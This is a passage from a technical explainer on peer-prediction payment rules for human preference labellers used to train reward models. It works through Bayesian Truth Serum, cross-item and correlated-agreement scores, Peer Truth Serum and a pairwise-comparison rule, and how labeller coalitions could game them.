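Extreme forecasts can also distort the scores. Because the predicted share is a geometric mean, a single forecast of 0% makes it zero and the surprise score infinite. A forecast close to zero also has a large effect. In the pool of 100, if one labeller who prefers B forecasts 0.01% for A instead of 42%, A's surprise score rises from 0.285 to 0.368, an increase larger than the honest average. With $\alpha = 1$, her prediction score falls to −5.8 and her loss offsets the others' gain, but a labeller could incur the same loss through a typing mistake.

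Carvalho and Larson's remedy is to mix a little of an even split into every forecast and every actual share. For two answers, the buyer replaces a forecast $y$ with

$$(1-\epsilon)\,y + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a forecast of 0% counts as 1%, every total lies between −9.2 and +4.6 at $\alpha = 1$, and one labeller in 100 can shift A's surprise score in the example by at most about 0.037. The correction slightly distorts the incentives, though the distortion shrinks with $\epsilon$.

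Carvalho and Larson call group size by far the most stringent condition. With few labellers, the actual share is a noisy and coarse measure of opinion. In Lehmann's example, the buyer can't compare a forecast that one person in 16 will give a particular answer with a real frequency unless at least 16 people respond. Buyers who collect three labels per comparison fall far short of that number.

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that the incentive to answer honestly can reverse in a group of three. In their example there is a 70% chance that 80% of people would choose A, and a 30% chance that only 10% would. A labeller who prefers A forecasts that 76% will choose it, and one who prefers B forecasts 34%. The example uses Prelec's version of the score for finite groups, which leaves out the labeller and one peer at a time and adds a small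 correction to avoid zeros. That leaves one person, so the "actual share" choosing A can only be one third or two thirds. If that person chose A, the share is two thirds, which is below the 76% she forecast, so A looks less popular than predicted even when all three chose it. An honest labeller who prefers A expects a total score of −0.45, while one who lies about her answer expects +0.30.

For a very large group with the same beliefs, Witkowski and Parkes calculate a score of +0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying. They assume the actual share will equal the labeller's 76% forecast. It will in fact be either 80% or 10%, and allowing for this gives +0.13 and −0.33, so honesty still scores higher. They add that the number of people BTS needs depends on the labellers' prior, which the buyer doesn't know. In the 0.7/0.3 example, the three-person version still favours honesty, with expected surprise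 scores of −0.03 for the truth and −0.15 for a lie. A buyer who saw only one small group's reports would struggle to tell which case applied.

### A version that works with three labellers

Witkowski and Parkes repair this with a rule they call the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. Labellers answer the same two questions, but the buyer no longer compares them with the whole pool. Each person's score depends on two others. For Ana, say these are Ben and Mia:

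1. The buyer takes Ben's forecast for A and measures its distance $\delta$ from 0% or 100%, whichever is closer.
2. If Ana answered A, the buyer raises Ben's forecast by $\delta$. If she answered B, the buyer lowers it by $\delta$.
3. The buyer scores this shifted forecast against Mia's answer, using the quadratic rule. A forecast $y$ for A earns $2y - y^2$ if Mia chose A and $1 - y^2$ if she chose B.
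4. The buyer scores Ana's own forecast against Mia's answer in the same way and adds the two results.

In the 0.7/0.3 example, suppose Ben prefers B and forecasts 42% for A. If Ana answers A, the buyer raises that forecast to 84%, and if she answers B, the buyer lowers it to zero. Ana prefers A and, if she knew Ben's view, would put the chance of Mia choosing A at 50%. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from using a forecast $y$ when one believes $p$ is $(p-y)^2$, so she wants the shifted forecast to be as close to 50% as possible. Since 84% is closer than zero, she answers A. If she preferred B, she would put the chance at 36%, which is closer to zero than to 84%, so she would answer B.

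This works in general because Ben's honest forecast always lies between the two beliefs Ana might hold about Mia after learning his view. The logarithmic rule doesn't reward the nearest forecast this way, so the repair requires the quadratic rule. Averaged over what Ben and Mia might think, Ana earns 0.636 on the shifted forecast by answering honestly and 0.524 by lying.

Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is an equilibrium for any group of three or more. The score always lies between 0 and 2, even for a forecast of 0% or 100%, so nobody ever owes the buyer money. The rule handles only two possible answers, so it works for a choice between A and B but not for a labelling form that also offers "about the same". Lehmann lists a successor by Radanovic and Faltings that allows more answers with as few as three people, but it still requires the common prior.

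The repair also lets labellers earn more for reports that carry no information. Three labellers who always answer A and forecast 100% each get the maximum score of 2, while honest labellers in the example average 1.39. Witkowski and Parkes offer a partial remedy for groups of four or more. The buyer sets a fixed budget, leaves one person out at random, pays the rest according to their scores, and gives the person left out whatever money remains. The group's total pay is then fixed, so honesty pays as much on average as any other equilibrium, but no more, and a small team of labellers has little reason to prefer it over always answering A.

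### Paying by surprise and choosing by surprise

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a related rule that uses the same two questions as BTS, but to choose which answer to believe rather than to set each labeller's pay. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, called the surprisingly popular answer.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority says no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who say no also expect most people to say yes. The average forecast for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so the rule correctly picks "no".

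The same reasoning applies when a response contains an error that most readers miss. Suppose a labeller compares two pieces of code. If the first one works, 90% of labellers will prefer it. If it has a subtle bug, 60% will still prefer it, because only 40% notice. Labellers know these figures and think both cases equally likely before they read, so each labeller's forecast of the share who prefer the first piece falls between 60% and 90%. If the bug is real, the actual share is 60%, which is lower than any forecast a well-informed labeller could make. The average forecast is 73%, so the rule chooses the second piece of code against the majority. BTS would reward the minority for the same reason, giving them a surprise score of +0.42, compared with −0.20 for the majority.

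Weighting votes by confidence can't replace the forecasts. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions that have opposite correct answers but draw the same votes and the same reported confidence from ideal respondents. No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

They tested the rule on 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists classed as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The gains were uneven:

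- On state capitals it cut errors by 48%.
- On general knowledge it cut them by only 14%. In that study the average forecasts lay between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, which left the rule few opportunities to overturn the majority.
- For a $100,000 artwork, an individual art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, and a majority vote of the professionals was right only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high price" verdict from a half to about a quarter.

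People who find forecasting difficult may answer 50%. Prelec and colleagues point out that this pulls the result back toward the majority vote, so the rule should neither help nor hurt much when labellers don't think about their forecasts. The surprisingly popular answer can still be wrong if the available evidence is misleading.

Those tests all had correct answers, but many preference comparisons don't. If 60% of careful readers sincerely prefer the friendlier of two poems and people had expected 73% to prefer it, the friendlier poem is still the majority's choice. The surprisingly popular rule would choose the other poem only because people overestimated the friendlier one's popularity. For questions of taste, a buyer can pay labellers according to how surprisingly popular their answers are and still train the reward model on the original labels. The surprisingly popular rule makes more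 sense for choosing labels when some labellers notice something the rest miss, such as a bug or a false citation.

Choosing answers this way also lets a labeller promote her favourite response by forecasting a low share for it, which makes its actual popularity look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people with BTS to discourage this, because the prediction score penalises false forecasts. In the 0.7/0.3 example with $\alpha = 1$, a labeller who believes A's share will be 58% but forecasts 10% loses about one point on the 70% kind. In a pool of 100, she moves the average forecast by half a percentage point.

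## Scoring many comparisons without asking for forecasts

BTS and the three-person version by Witkowski and Parkes require a labeller to give both a choice and a forecast of how others will choose on every comparison. If a forecast takes ten seconds, someone with 200 comparisons spends more than half an hour on forecasts. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, add that forms for entering beliefs are cumbersome to design and that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. They expect rules that need only the choices to have a better chance of adoption.

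The forecasts gave the buyer a baseline for how common an answer would have been anyway, so that nobody earned points just for choosing the popular one. When each person labels many comparisons, the buyer can get a similar baseline from the labels on other comparisons.

### Subtracting the agreement that comes for free

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed the original cross-item score, which rewards two labellers for agreeing on a comparison and subtracts the agreement their general habits would produce. For Ana and Ben it works like this:

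1. The buyer picks a comparison that both have labelled and gives Ana 1 if their labels match and 0 if they don't.
2. The buyer takes some of Ana's other comparisons and some of Ben's, with no comparison in both sets, and counts how often each answered A. Say Ana did so 60% of the time and Ben 70%.
3. Two people with those habits would match by chance $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 54\%$ of the time.
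4. The buyer subtracts this from the first figure, so Ana scores +0.46 for a match and −0.54 for a mismatch.

In symbols, Ana's score is

$$\mathbf{1}[x_i = x_j] - \big(\bar a_i \bar a_j + (1-\bar a_i)(1-\bar a_j)\big)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two labels on the shared comparison, the first term is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_j$ are the shares of A among the other labels. The smallest version takes just one other label from each person, so it works with two labellers and three comparisons.

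In the 0.7/0.3 example, two honest labellers match on a shared comparison 58% of the time, since $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ on either kind of comparison. They match 50% of the time across different comparisons, so they earn 0.08 on average. If Ana and Ben always answer A, they match every time in both cases and earn $1 - 1 = 0$. They also average zero if each flips a separate coin. A labeller who stops reading while her peer stays honest averages zero too, because she matches him no more often on the shared comparison than across different ones.

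The score also solves Miller and colleagues' original problem without needing their common prior. In their example, Ana prefers the second response but thinks Ben has only a 46% chance of agreeing with her. That is still well above the 35% of comparisons on which Ben answers "second" overall. Each time Ana answers "first", she also raises her own share of "first" answers, which increases the amount the buyer subtracts on her other comparisons. With that effect included, answering "second" earns her +0.11 and answering "first" earns −0.11. Always answering "first", which scored well under the earlier rule, now earns nothing.

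Dasgupta and Ghosh also let the labeller decide whether to make the effort of reading. In their model each comparison has a correct answer, a labeller who reads finds it with probability $p$, and one who doesn't read is right half the time. Honest labellers with the same $p$ then average

$$2(2p-1)^2 P_A P_B$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of comparisons on which A and B are correct. (Dasgupta and Ghosh print the formula without the factor of 2, which makes no difference to their argument.) With $p = 0.7$ and an even split this gives 0.08 again. If A is correct on 95% of comparisons, it drops to 0.015. A buyer whose labellers value the effort of reading at ten cents would have to pay more than $1.25 a point in the even case and about $6.60 in the lopsided one. Shuffling the order of the responses keeps the split near even at no cost, though it won't help much if labellers can recognise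 the usual winner in some other way.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful reading and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds for labellers who differ in skill, as long as each would be right at least half the time after reading, which the buyer can check by screening them. They also prove that honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if there is some chance, however small, that a comparison also goes to a trusted labeller who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The buyer doesn't need to know who the trusted people are. This works because a labeller in a pool that always answers A earns nothing, but if she reads, she earns a little whenever her peer is trusted. With a 5% chance of a trusted peer, reading gains her only 0.004 of a point, so the buyer would have to pay $25 a point to cover ten cents of effort.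 At that rate, an honest pool would cost the buyer $2 per comparison.

The scores are also noisy. An honest labeller averages 0.08 per comparison, but her score on any single comparison is typically about half a point above or below that. She needs roughly 150 scored comparisons before her average is likely to be clearly above zero.

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that labellers don't know who their peers are, and so don't collude. Shnayder and colleagues also require that nobody can tell which comparisons earn the reward and which set the penalty, and they show each labeller the comparisons in a different random order. Two labellers who could tell could both answer A on the shared comparison, give opposite answers on the two that set the penalty, and score a full point.

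### Forms with more than two answers

Many labelling forms also ask how much better the preferred response is, and exact matching then gives labellers a reason to be vague. Take a form with three buttons: "A much better", "A slightly better" and "B better". Two people who both prefer A will often disagree about how much. For every pair of answers $i$ and $j$, Shnayder and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j$$

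where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one honest labeller answers $i$ and another answers $j$ on the same comparison, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the overall shares of those answers. The difference is how much more often that pair of answers comes up on the same comparison than on different ones. Here is an invented case in which 30% of answers are "much", 30% "slightly" and 40% "B":

| Ana's judgement | Ben: A much better | Ben: A slightly better | Ben: B better |
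|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| A slightly better | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| B better | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.13 |

If only exact matches count, honest labellers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.20. If both press "much better" whenever they prefer A at all, they also earn the two entries of 0.03, for a total of 0.26. Exaggerating therefore earns them more, and the buyer loses the distinction between strong and slight preferences that the form was meant to record.

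Shnayder and colleagues' rule, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as matching whenever their entry in the table is positive. "Much" and "slightly" now match, so honest labellers earn 0.26 without exaggerating. No other plan earns more, because honest labellers already collect every positive entry and none of the negative ones. A labeller who always gives the same answer still averages zero, since each row and column of the table sums to zero. When there are only two possible answers and labellers' answers are positively correlated, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

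Labellers who exaggerate also score 0.26 in this example, so they lose nothing by it. Shnayder and colleagues call a rule informed truthful if no plan scores higher than honesty and every plan that ignores the responses scores lower. Under a strongly truthful rule, every other plan would also score lower, except one in which everybody swaps the labels in the same way. Correlated Agreement always meets the weaker standard. It meets the stronger one if no two answers have the same pattern of plus and minus signs and the table has no symmetry that lets two labellers relabel their answers differently without losing points. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some tables no rule of this type can be strongly truthful.

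They checked how often these conditions hold in 325,523 grades that students on an online course platform gave each other on 104 questions. Exact matching would be strongly truthful for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more. Correlated Agreement would be strongly truthful for roughly half of the 104 questions. These results assume that the students graded honestly, which nobody checked. Still, labels such as "much better" and "slightly better" form a scale, as grades do, so a buyer whose form uses them has good reason to avoid exact matching.

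The buyer needs to know only the signs of the entries, not their sizes, and can estimate the signs from the labels. To stop labellers from influencing their own scoring, the buyer splits the comparisons into two random halves and uses the signs from one half to score the other. The number of comparisons needed grows with the cube of the number of answers, so a form with four answers may need eight times as many as a form with two. It also grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the most that any plan could gain over honesty.

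Few labellers will work out an equilibrium. They are more likely to try different strategies and notice which ones pay. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that labellers who learn this way over repeated rounds converge on honest reporting under Correlated Agreement. The result applies when there are two possible answers and requires a condition on how fully labellers exploit the strategy that has paid best so far.

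### Paying more for a match on a rare answer

Another way to discount popular answers is to pay less when labellers match on them. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) describe a buyer who collects reports in rounds and publishes a running tally of the answers. In the rule's basic form, a labeller who matches a peer earns 1 divided by that answer's share of the tally, and one who doesn't match earns nothing.

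In Miller and colleagues' example, the tally would settle at 65% "first" and 35% "second". A match on "first" then earns 1.54 and a match on "second" earns 2.86. When Ana judges the second response better, she expects to earn 1.33 by answering "second" and 0.82 by answering "first", so she does better by answering honestly even though Ben will probably disagree with her.

Those two figures are also the factors by which Ana's judgement changed her beliefs about Ben. The rule works if a labeller's judgement raises her estimate of the probability that others will give her own answer by a larger factor than for any other answer. Faltings and colleagues call this condition self-predicting. With two possible answers, it holds whenever one person's judgement makes it more likely that others judge the same way. They prefer this condition to requiring that people expect a majority to agree with them,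 because someone unhappy with a highly rated product may well think she got a bad sample and most customers are satisfied.

Labellers must start with the same expectations, and the tally must be close to them, but each labeller may revise those expectations differently after reading. Faltings and colleagues consider allowing this an important step because they know of no realistic setting in which everyone's beliefs would match after seeing the evidence. They show that, under the self-predicting condition, only this rule and rescaled versions of it have these properties. The early rounds are harder because a tally with few reports may be far from what labellers expect.

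It isn't obvious what to tally for preference labels. One comparison usually has about three past labels, which is too few. A tally over many comparisons treats them all as samples of the same thing, and it will stay near 50% for each answer if the software shuffles the responses. Every match then pays 2, and honest labellers in the 0.7/0.3 example average 1.16. If the whole pool always answers A, the tally moves toward 100% A, where a match pays only 1. But if everyone checks the tally and gives whichever answer is currently rarer, they all match and earn at least 2 without reading the responses. Faltings and colleagues rule this out by assuming that labellers take part only once and don't collude.

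### A rule built for comparisons

Cross-item scores rely on the comparisons being alike before anyone labels them, and on a label for one being no help in predicting the label for another. Comparisons from unrelated prompts, with the responses shuffled, come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Comparing several responses to the same prompt violates the second condition, because a response that wins one comparison is more likely to win the next.

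Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ana and Ben both compare the middle response with the worst one, and the buyer sets the penalty by checking whether Ana's label on that pair matches Ben's label on the best and worst responses. Honest labellers match 53% of the time on the shared pair, but 56% of the time across the two different pairs, because both mostly vote against the worst response. Careful, honest labellers would therefore lose 0.03 on average.

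In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen and colleagues use the links between comparisons as the basis for the score. Each labeller needs to judge only one pair. Call the responses $a$, $a'$ and $a''$, and write a label as $+1$ if the labeller prefers the response named first and $-1$ otherwise. Then:

1. Ana compares $(a, a')$ and reports $s_i$.
2. Ben compares $(a'', a')$ and reports $s_j$.
3. Mia compares $(a'', a)$ and reports $s_k$.
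4. The buyer pays Ana $s_i s_j - s_i s_k$, which rewards her for agreeing with Ben and penalises her for agreeing with Mia.

If Ana finds $a$ better than $a'$, that is some evidence that $a$ is strong and that $a'$ is weak. She should therefore expect the third response to do better against $a'$ in Ben's comparison than against $a$ in Mia's.

Ana's payment is +2 if the three labels rank $a''$ between her two responses, with the one she preferred first. It is −2 if the labels form a cycle, such as $a$ over $a'$, $a'$ over $a''$ and $a''$ over $a$. If $a''$ beats both of the others or loses to both, she gets 0. Adding 2 to every payment would ensure that no one owes money.

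Suppose the scores are 1 for $a$, 0 for $a'$ and 0.5 for $a''$. If Ben is honest, he prefers $a''$ with probability 62%, so his label averages +0.245. If Mia is honest, she prefers $a''$ with probability 38%, so her label averages −0.245. Ana then expects $0.245 + 0.245 = +0.49$ if she reports $a$ over $a'$, and −0.49 if she reports the reverse.

Ana doesn't know the scores and has to rely on her reading, so 27% of the time she will honestly prefer the worse response and lose by reporting that preference. If the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 are equally likely to belong to the three responses in any order, her honest answer earns +0.11 on average and the opposite answer earns −0.11. If all three labellers always choose the response named first, Ana earns $1 - 1 = 0$.

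The guarantee depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer $a$ to $a'$ and most prefer $a'$ to $a''$, then the majority preferring $a$ to $a''$ is larger than either. For example, if the first two majorities are 60% and 70%, more than 70% must prefer $a$ to $a''$. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property when the scores differ, so a buyer who plans to fit a standard reward model has already assumed it.

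Honest labellers can lose on average even when the majority preferences all fit one ranking. In a counterexample from Chen and colleagues, 90% prefer the best response to the middle one and 90% prefer the middle one to the worst, but only 60% prefer the best to the worst. Honest labellers who don't know the order would then lose 0.21 on average. Preferences like these could occur if the best and worst responses differ so much in style that people find them hard to compare.

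If the stronger property holds, honesty is an equilibrium, and it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers. Chen and colleagues don't rule out better-paid equilibria in which people follow different strategies, though they think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally. A coalition might be willing to coordinate that much. The model also leaves out the effort of reading and any wish to distort the ranking.

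They also assume that labellers are alike beforehand, so it doesn't matter who gets which pair. This seems reasonable when labellers are judging whether an explanation is clear. But on a political topic, a labeller whose two peers are both on the other side may score higher by misreporting.

The buyer must ensure that someone labels the two linking pairs. If the planned comparisons don't include them, adding them can multiply the number of pairs by up to six. With three responses to a prompt, the rule needs only the three possible pairs, so the buyer doesn't have to add any. The buyer can also use each label to calculate the other two labellers' payments.

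### Sushi rankings and music listeners

Chen and colleagues tested the comparison rule on a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. To limit differences in taste, they selected 249 women of similar age and region who had spent at least five minutes on the ranking. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers at random, read the three choices off the rankings and calculated the payment. They repeated this 100 times and took the average.

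The average payment was 0.137, and 76% of the women received more than zero. When the researchers replaced everyone's choices with coin flips, only about half did, as expected by chance. When they replaced only one woman's choices, she also tended to earn less than with her real ones. The results were similar across all 5,000 people in the survey, with an average of 0.138 and 78.5% above zero, and in five other subgroups, where the average ranged from 0.105 to 0.175.

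The rule worked even though the data didn't fully satisfy its assumption. Among the 249 women, the majorities pointed the same way for every set of three kinds, but only 69% of the sets met the stronger condition. But after 100 draws each, 24% of the women scored zero or less, presumably because their tastes were unusual. A buyer who dismissed people based on their scores would lose some of them. The survey didn't pay anyone by the rule, so the test shows how the score treats sincere and random answers, but not how people would behave if their pay depended on it.

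In a second test, Chen and colleagues applied the same payment formula to 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. They recorded whether each user listened to a given artist, then rewarded the user for agreeing with a friend and penalised them for agreeing with a stranger. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% of users listened to, the average payment was 0.37 and 76% of users earned more than zero. When answers were random, the average payment was close to zero. Average payments ranged from 0.422 for Rihanna to 0.137 for the Beatles, whose listeners were less concentrated among friends.

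This supports the general idea that the formula works whenever one peer is more likely than another to share a labeller's judgement, but it doesn't cover comparisons. A buyer who worries about friends discussing their answers is also unlikely to want to pay labellers for agreeing with their friends.

### A proposal still waiting for its proofs

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, directly address preference labelling for language models. Unlike Chen and colleagues' model, theirs covers both effort and honesty, and it makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward modelling. They define three properties a good rule should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, $\omega$-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Judging by their names, these require a rule to prevent labellers from settling into answering without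 reading, make honesty at least approximately an equilibrium, and reward effort.

They then propose a family of rules called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. They don't claim in the abstract to have proved any of the three, so for now a buyer should treat the proposal as a research plan.

| Rule | What a labeller provides | What the rule assumes | What honest labelling is guaranteed |
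|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-item score | A label on each of several comparisons, some shared with a peer | Two answers, comparisons alike beforehand, peers unknown to each other, readers right at least half the time | It is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more |
| Correlated Agreement | The same, with any number of answers | Comparisons alike beforehand, and a buyer who knows which answers tend to go together or has enough labels to estimate it | No plan pays more, and plans that ignore the responses pay less |
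| Peer Truth Serum | One label | Shared expectations close to the published tally, self-predicting beliefs, no collusion | It is an equilibrium |
| Comparison rule from *Carrot and Stick* | One label, with two peers on the linking pairs | Strong stochastic transitivity, labellers alike beforehand | It is an equilibrium, and pays more than any other in which everyone follows the same strategy, except reversing all answers |
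| Acyclic Peer Agreement | Labels on pairs of responses | The usual assumptions of reward modelling, plus a choice of effort | Nothing proved so far, three properties hoped for |

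## Testing the scores against agreements made in advance

Most of the guarantees for BTS and the cross-item scores concern equilibria, in which each labeller does what is best for her given what the others do. But members of a coalition can agree on a rule, such as "always answer A", before they see any comparison, and someone can enforce it even when a member would earn more by breaking it.

The BTS examples below use the same pool as before, in which 70% of careful readers prefer A on half of the comparisons and 30% prefer it on the other half. If everyone in the pool reports honestly, the average surprise score is 0.069.

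### Everyone gives the same answer

A pool that always answers A and forecasts that 100% of answers will be A has a surprise score of zero. By Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem, no equilibrium gives a large pool a higher average surprise score than honesty does.

In August 2026 Mytsyk and colleagues proved a related result for pools that agree in advance how often a labeller should report A when she prefers A, and how often when she prefers B. Everyone follows these odds independently and forecasts as accurately as possible. In a very large pool, no choice of odds earns a higher surprise score than honesty, and any choice that sometimes gives the same report for both preferences earns less. For example, labellers who agree to report A when they prefer it and to toss a coin when they prefer B would average 0.023, a third of what honest labellers earn.

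Neither result accounts for the effort of reading, which a pool that always answers A can skip. With $\alpha = 0.5$, honest labelling earns only 0.035 points more per comparison than always answering A. If each labeller values the effort of reading at ten cents per comparison, the buyer has to pay about $2.90 a point before the pool as a whole would rather read.

### Everyone swaps A and B

Kong and colleagues point out that the guarantee for Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) isn't strict, because a pool that reverses all its answers and adjusts its forecasts to match earns as much as an honest one.

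Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a buyer can't avoid this tie without outside knowledge. Imagine a red batch in which 80% of the comparisons are of the 70% kind, and a blue batch in which only 20% are. Suppose that some rule always pays an honest pool more than a swapping pool, even though the buyer doesn't know which batch the labellers have. Then:

1. On the red batch, an honest pool earns more than a swapping pool.
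2. A swapping pool on the red batch sends the same pattern of answers and forecasts as an honest pool on the blue batch, so those two earn the same.
3. On the blue batch, an honest pool earns more than a swapping pool.
4. A swapping pool on the blue batch sends the same pattern as an honest pool on the red batch, so those two earn the same.

Together, these steps imply that an honest pool on the red batch earns more than itself, which is impossible, so no such rule can exist. By similar reasoning, if honesty is an equilibrium for every prior, swapping is also an equilibrium.

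A buyer who knows something about the prior can distinguish swapping from honesty when one answer is more common than the other. In the example from Miller and colleagues, the new model's response always comes first and careful readers prefer it 65% of the time, so a pool that swaps its answers would choose it only 35% of the time. Under their logarithmic rule, swapping scores −0.76 on average and honesty scores −0.63. This works only because the split is uneven, which is why Kong and colleagues often assume that one answer is more common. If the software shuffles the responses, labellers choose each position half the time, and a swapping pool looks honest even to a buyer who knows the prior. The buyer can still detect the swap by counting how often labellers choose the new model's response rather than the first position.

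Swapping saves no effort, and a pool is unlikely to drift into it. If one labeller in ten swaps and everyone forecasts accordingly, the average surprise score falls from 0.069 to 0.044. At two in ten it is 0.024, and at five in ten it is zero. Swapping becomes the better choice for an individual only when more than half the pool swaps.

A badly worded form could still produce a swap by accident, if everyone reads "1" as the worse response when the buyer meant the better one. A pool that wanted to teach the reward model the opposite of what people prefer could also swap the labels deliberately without losing pay.

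### Everyone forecasts wrongly on purpose

All of this assumes accurate forecasts. Suppose instead that the pool always answers A but everyone forecasts that 50% will answer A. A's actual share is twice its predicted share, so each labeller gets a surprise score of $\ln 2 = 0.693$, ten times the average for honest labellers.

The prediction score takes some of this back. Its average over the pool is always the negative of the average surprise score, so with $\bar{x}_k$ for the actual share of answer $k$ and $\bar{y}_k$ for its predicted share,

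$$\text{average total} = (1-\alpha)\sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

The sum is zero if everyone forecasts perfectly, and it grows as the forecasts get worse. With $\alpha$ below 1, the pool as a whole therefore earns more by forecasting badly. An honest pool earns a little this way because its members can't be sure which kind of comparison they are looking at. A coalition can be wrong on purpose, and by as much as it likes:

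| What the whole pool does | Average surprise score | Average total, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Average total, $\alpha = 1$ | Average total, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, report and forecast honestly | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0 | −0.035 |
| Swap A and B, forecast accordingly | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0 | −0.035 |
| Always A, forecast 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A, forecast 50% | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0 | −0.347 |
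| Always A, forecast 1% | 4.605 | 2.303 | 0 | −2.303 |

Setting $\alpha$ above 1 penalizes false forecasts, but an honest pool then earns less than one that always answers A and forecasts accurately. When $\alpha$ is exactly 1, every plan averages zero, so labellers do best with the one that takes the least effort.

Each member has an incentive to break the agreement to forecast 50%. In a pool of 100 with $\alpha = 0.5$, a member who secretly forecasts 100% avoids a penalty of 0.347, while her forecast lowers everyone's surprise score, including hers, by only 0.007. Her total nearly doubles, from 0.347 to 0.686. If everyone did the same, everyone's total would fall to zero.

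The plan is therefore not an equilibrium, so a theorem that ranks equilibria doesn't apply to it. Mytsyk and colleagues' result doesn't apply either, because it assumes that each labeller makes the forecast that maximises her own prediction score. Both assumptions fail when somebody else decides what members submit. One person might operate all the accounts, or a manager at a labelling company might hand out the answers and forecasts and check that people enter them. Mytsyk and colleagues also note that a gap between answers and forecasts can open without enforcement. If answers converge on A before the forecasts catch up, A earns a positive surprise score until they do.

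Changing $\alpha$ doesn't remove the profit. Suppose reading again takes effort worth ten cents, and the buyer pays just enough per point for an honest pool to do as well as one that always answers A and forecasts accurately. Each member of the coalition that forecasts 50% then earns about $1.00 per comparison, whatever the value of $\alpha$, because the factor $1-\alpha$ cancels out.

A weight close to 1 makes the coalition harder to hold together. At the same pay levels, a member who abandons the agreement gains about $0.98 per comparison if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about $8.90 if it is 0.9. But at 0.9 the buyer has to pay $14.40 a point instead of $2.90, and an honest labeller who is outvoted 70 to 30 loses more than $8 on that comparison. Few people would accept such a job, and guaranteeing that nobody could owe money would be very expensive for the buyer.

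Labellers can also agree to falsify only the forecasts. Everyone reads and answers honestly, but half of the pool forecasts 99% for A and the other half forecasts 1%. The geometric mean is then about 10% for both answers, so both look far more popular than predicted. The average surprise score is 1.70, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the pool averages 0.85 in total. The buyer gets honest labels but awards about 24 times as many points for them.

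A buyer who looks at the reports should notice coalitions this large. A hundred identical answers would stand out, as would forecasts of 1% and 99% from people who chose the same response. A few labellers pushing one answer in an otherwise honest pool would be much harder to notice.

### Why enforcement gains less without forecasts

Labellers make no forecasts under a cross-item score, so they have none to falsify. According to Kong and Schoenebeck, Dasgupta and Ghosh's version scores every labeller at least as highly under honesty as under any other plan, including plans that aren't equilibria. Labellers held to an agreement to always answer A score zero, compared with 0.08 for honest labellers. If both labellers in a pair swap A and B, they still average 0.08, but if only one does, both average −0.08.

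The scores protect against agreements made in advance only if the comparisons are alike before anyone reads them and each labeller sees them in a separate random order. A plan such as "A on the third comparison and B on the fourth" is then equivalent to answering at random, because the third comparison one labeller sees isn't the third another sees. The protection fails if colluding labellers can recognise a comparison and look up the answer they agreed for it.

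Kong and Schoenebeck designed a rule with a stronger guarantee for buyers who have many labels per person. It works over the whole batch:

1. The buyer counts how often each combination of answers occurs when Ana and Ben label the same comparison.
2. The buyer compares those counts with what two unrelated labellers with the same habits would produce.
3. Ana's pay depends on how far apart the two are, which measures how much information her labels carry about Ben's.

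With an unlimited number of comparisons, honesty is every labeller's best choice whatever the others do. When an honest labeller switches to another strategy, nobody's expected pay rises, so a coalition of any size gains nothing by agreeing in advance to switch.

With only 20 or 30 shared comparisons, though, chance patterns will look like shared information, and people who click at random will earn something. Unlike Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, this one also lets a single labeller swap all her answers and still receive full pay, because reversed labels carry as much information as honest ones.

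### Designing payments against a whole pool

Miller and colleagues' rule works on a single comparison without asking for forecasts, but a pool that always gives the same answer can earn more than an honest one. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, investigated which coalitions a buyer could deter through the design of the payments. They assume that everyone knows the prior and that each report is positive or negative. A person's pay depends on her own report and on how many of the other reports were positive. A computer then searches for the cheapest payments that satisfy the buyer's conditions.

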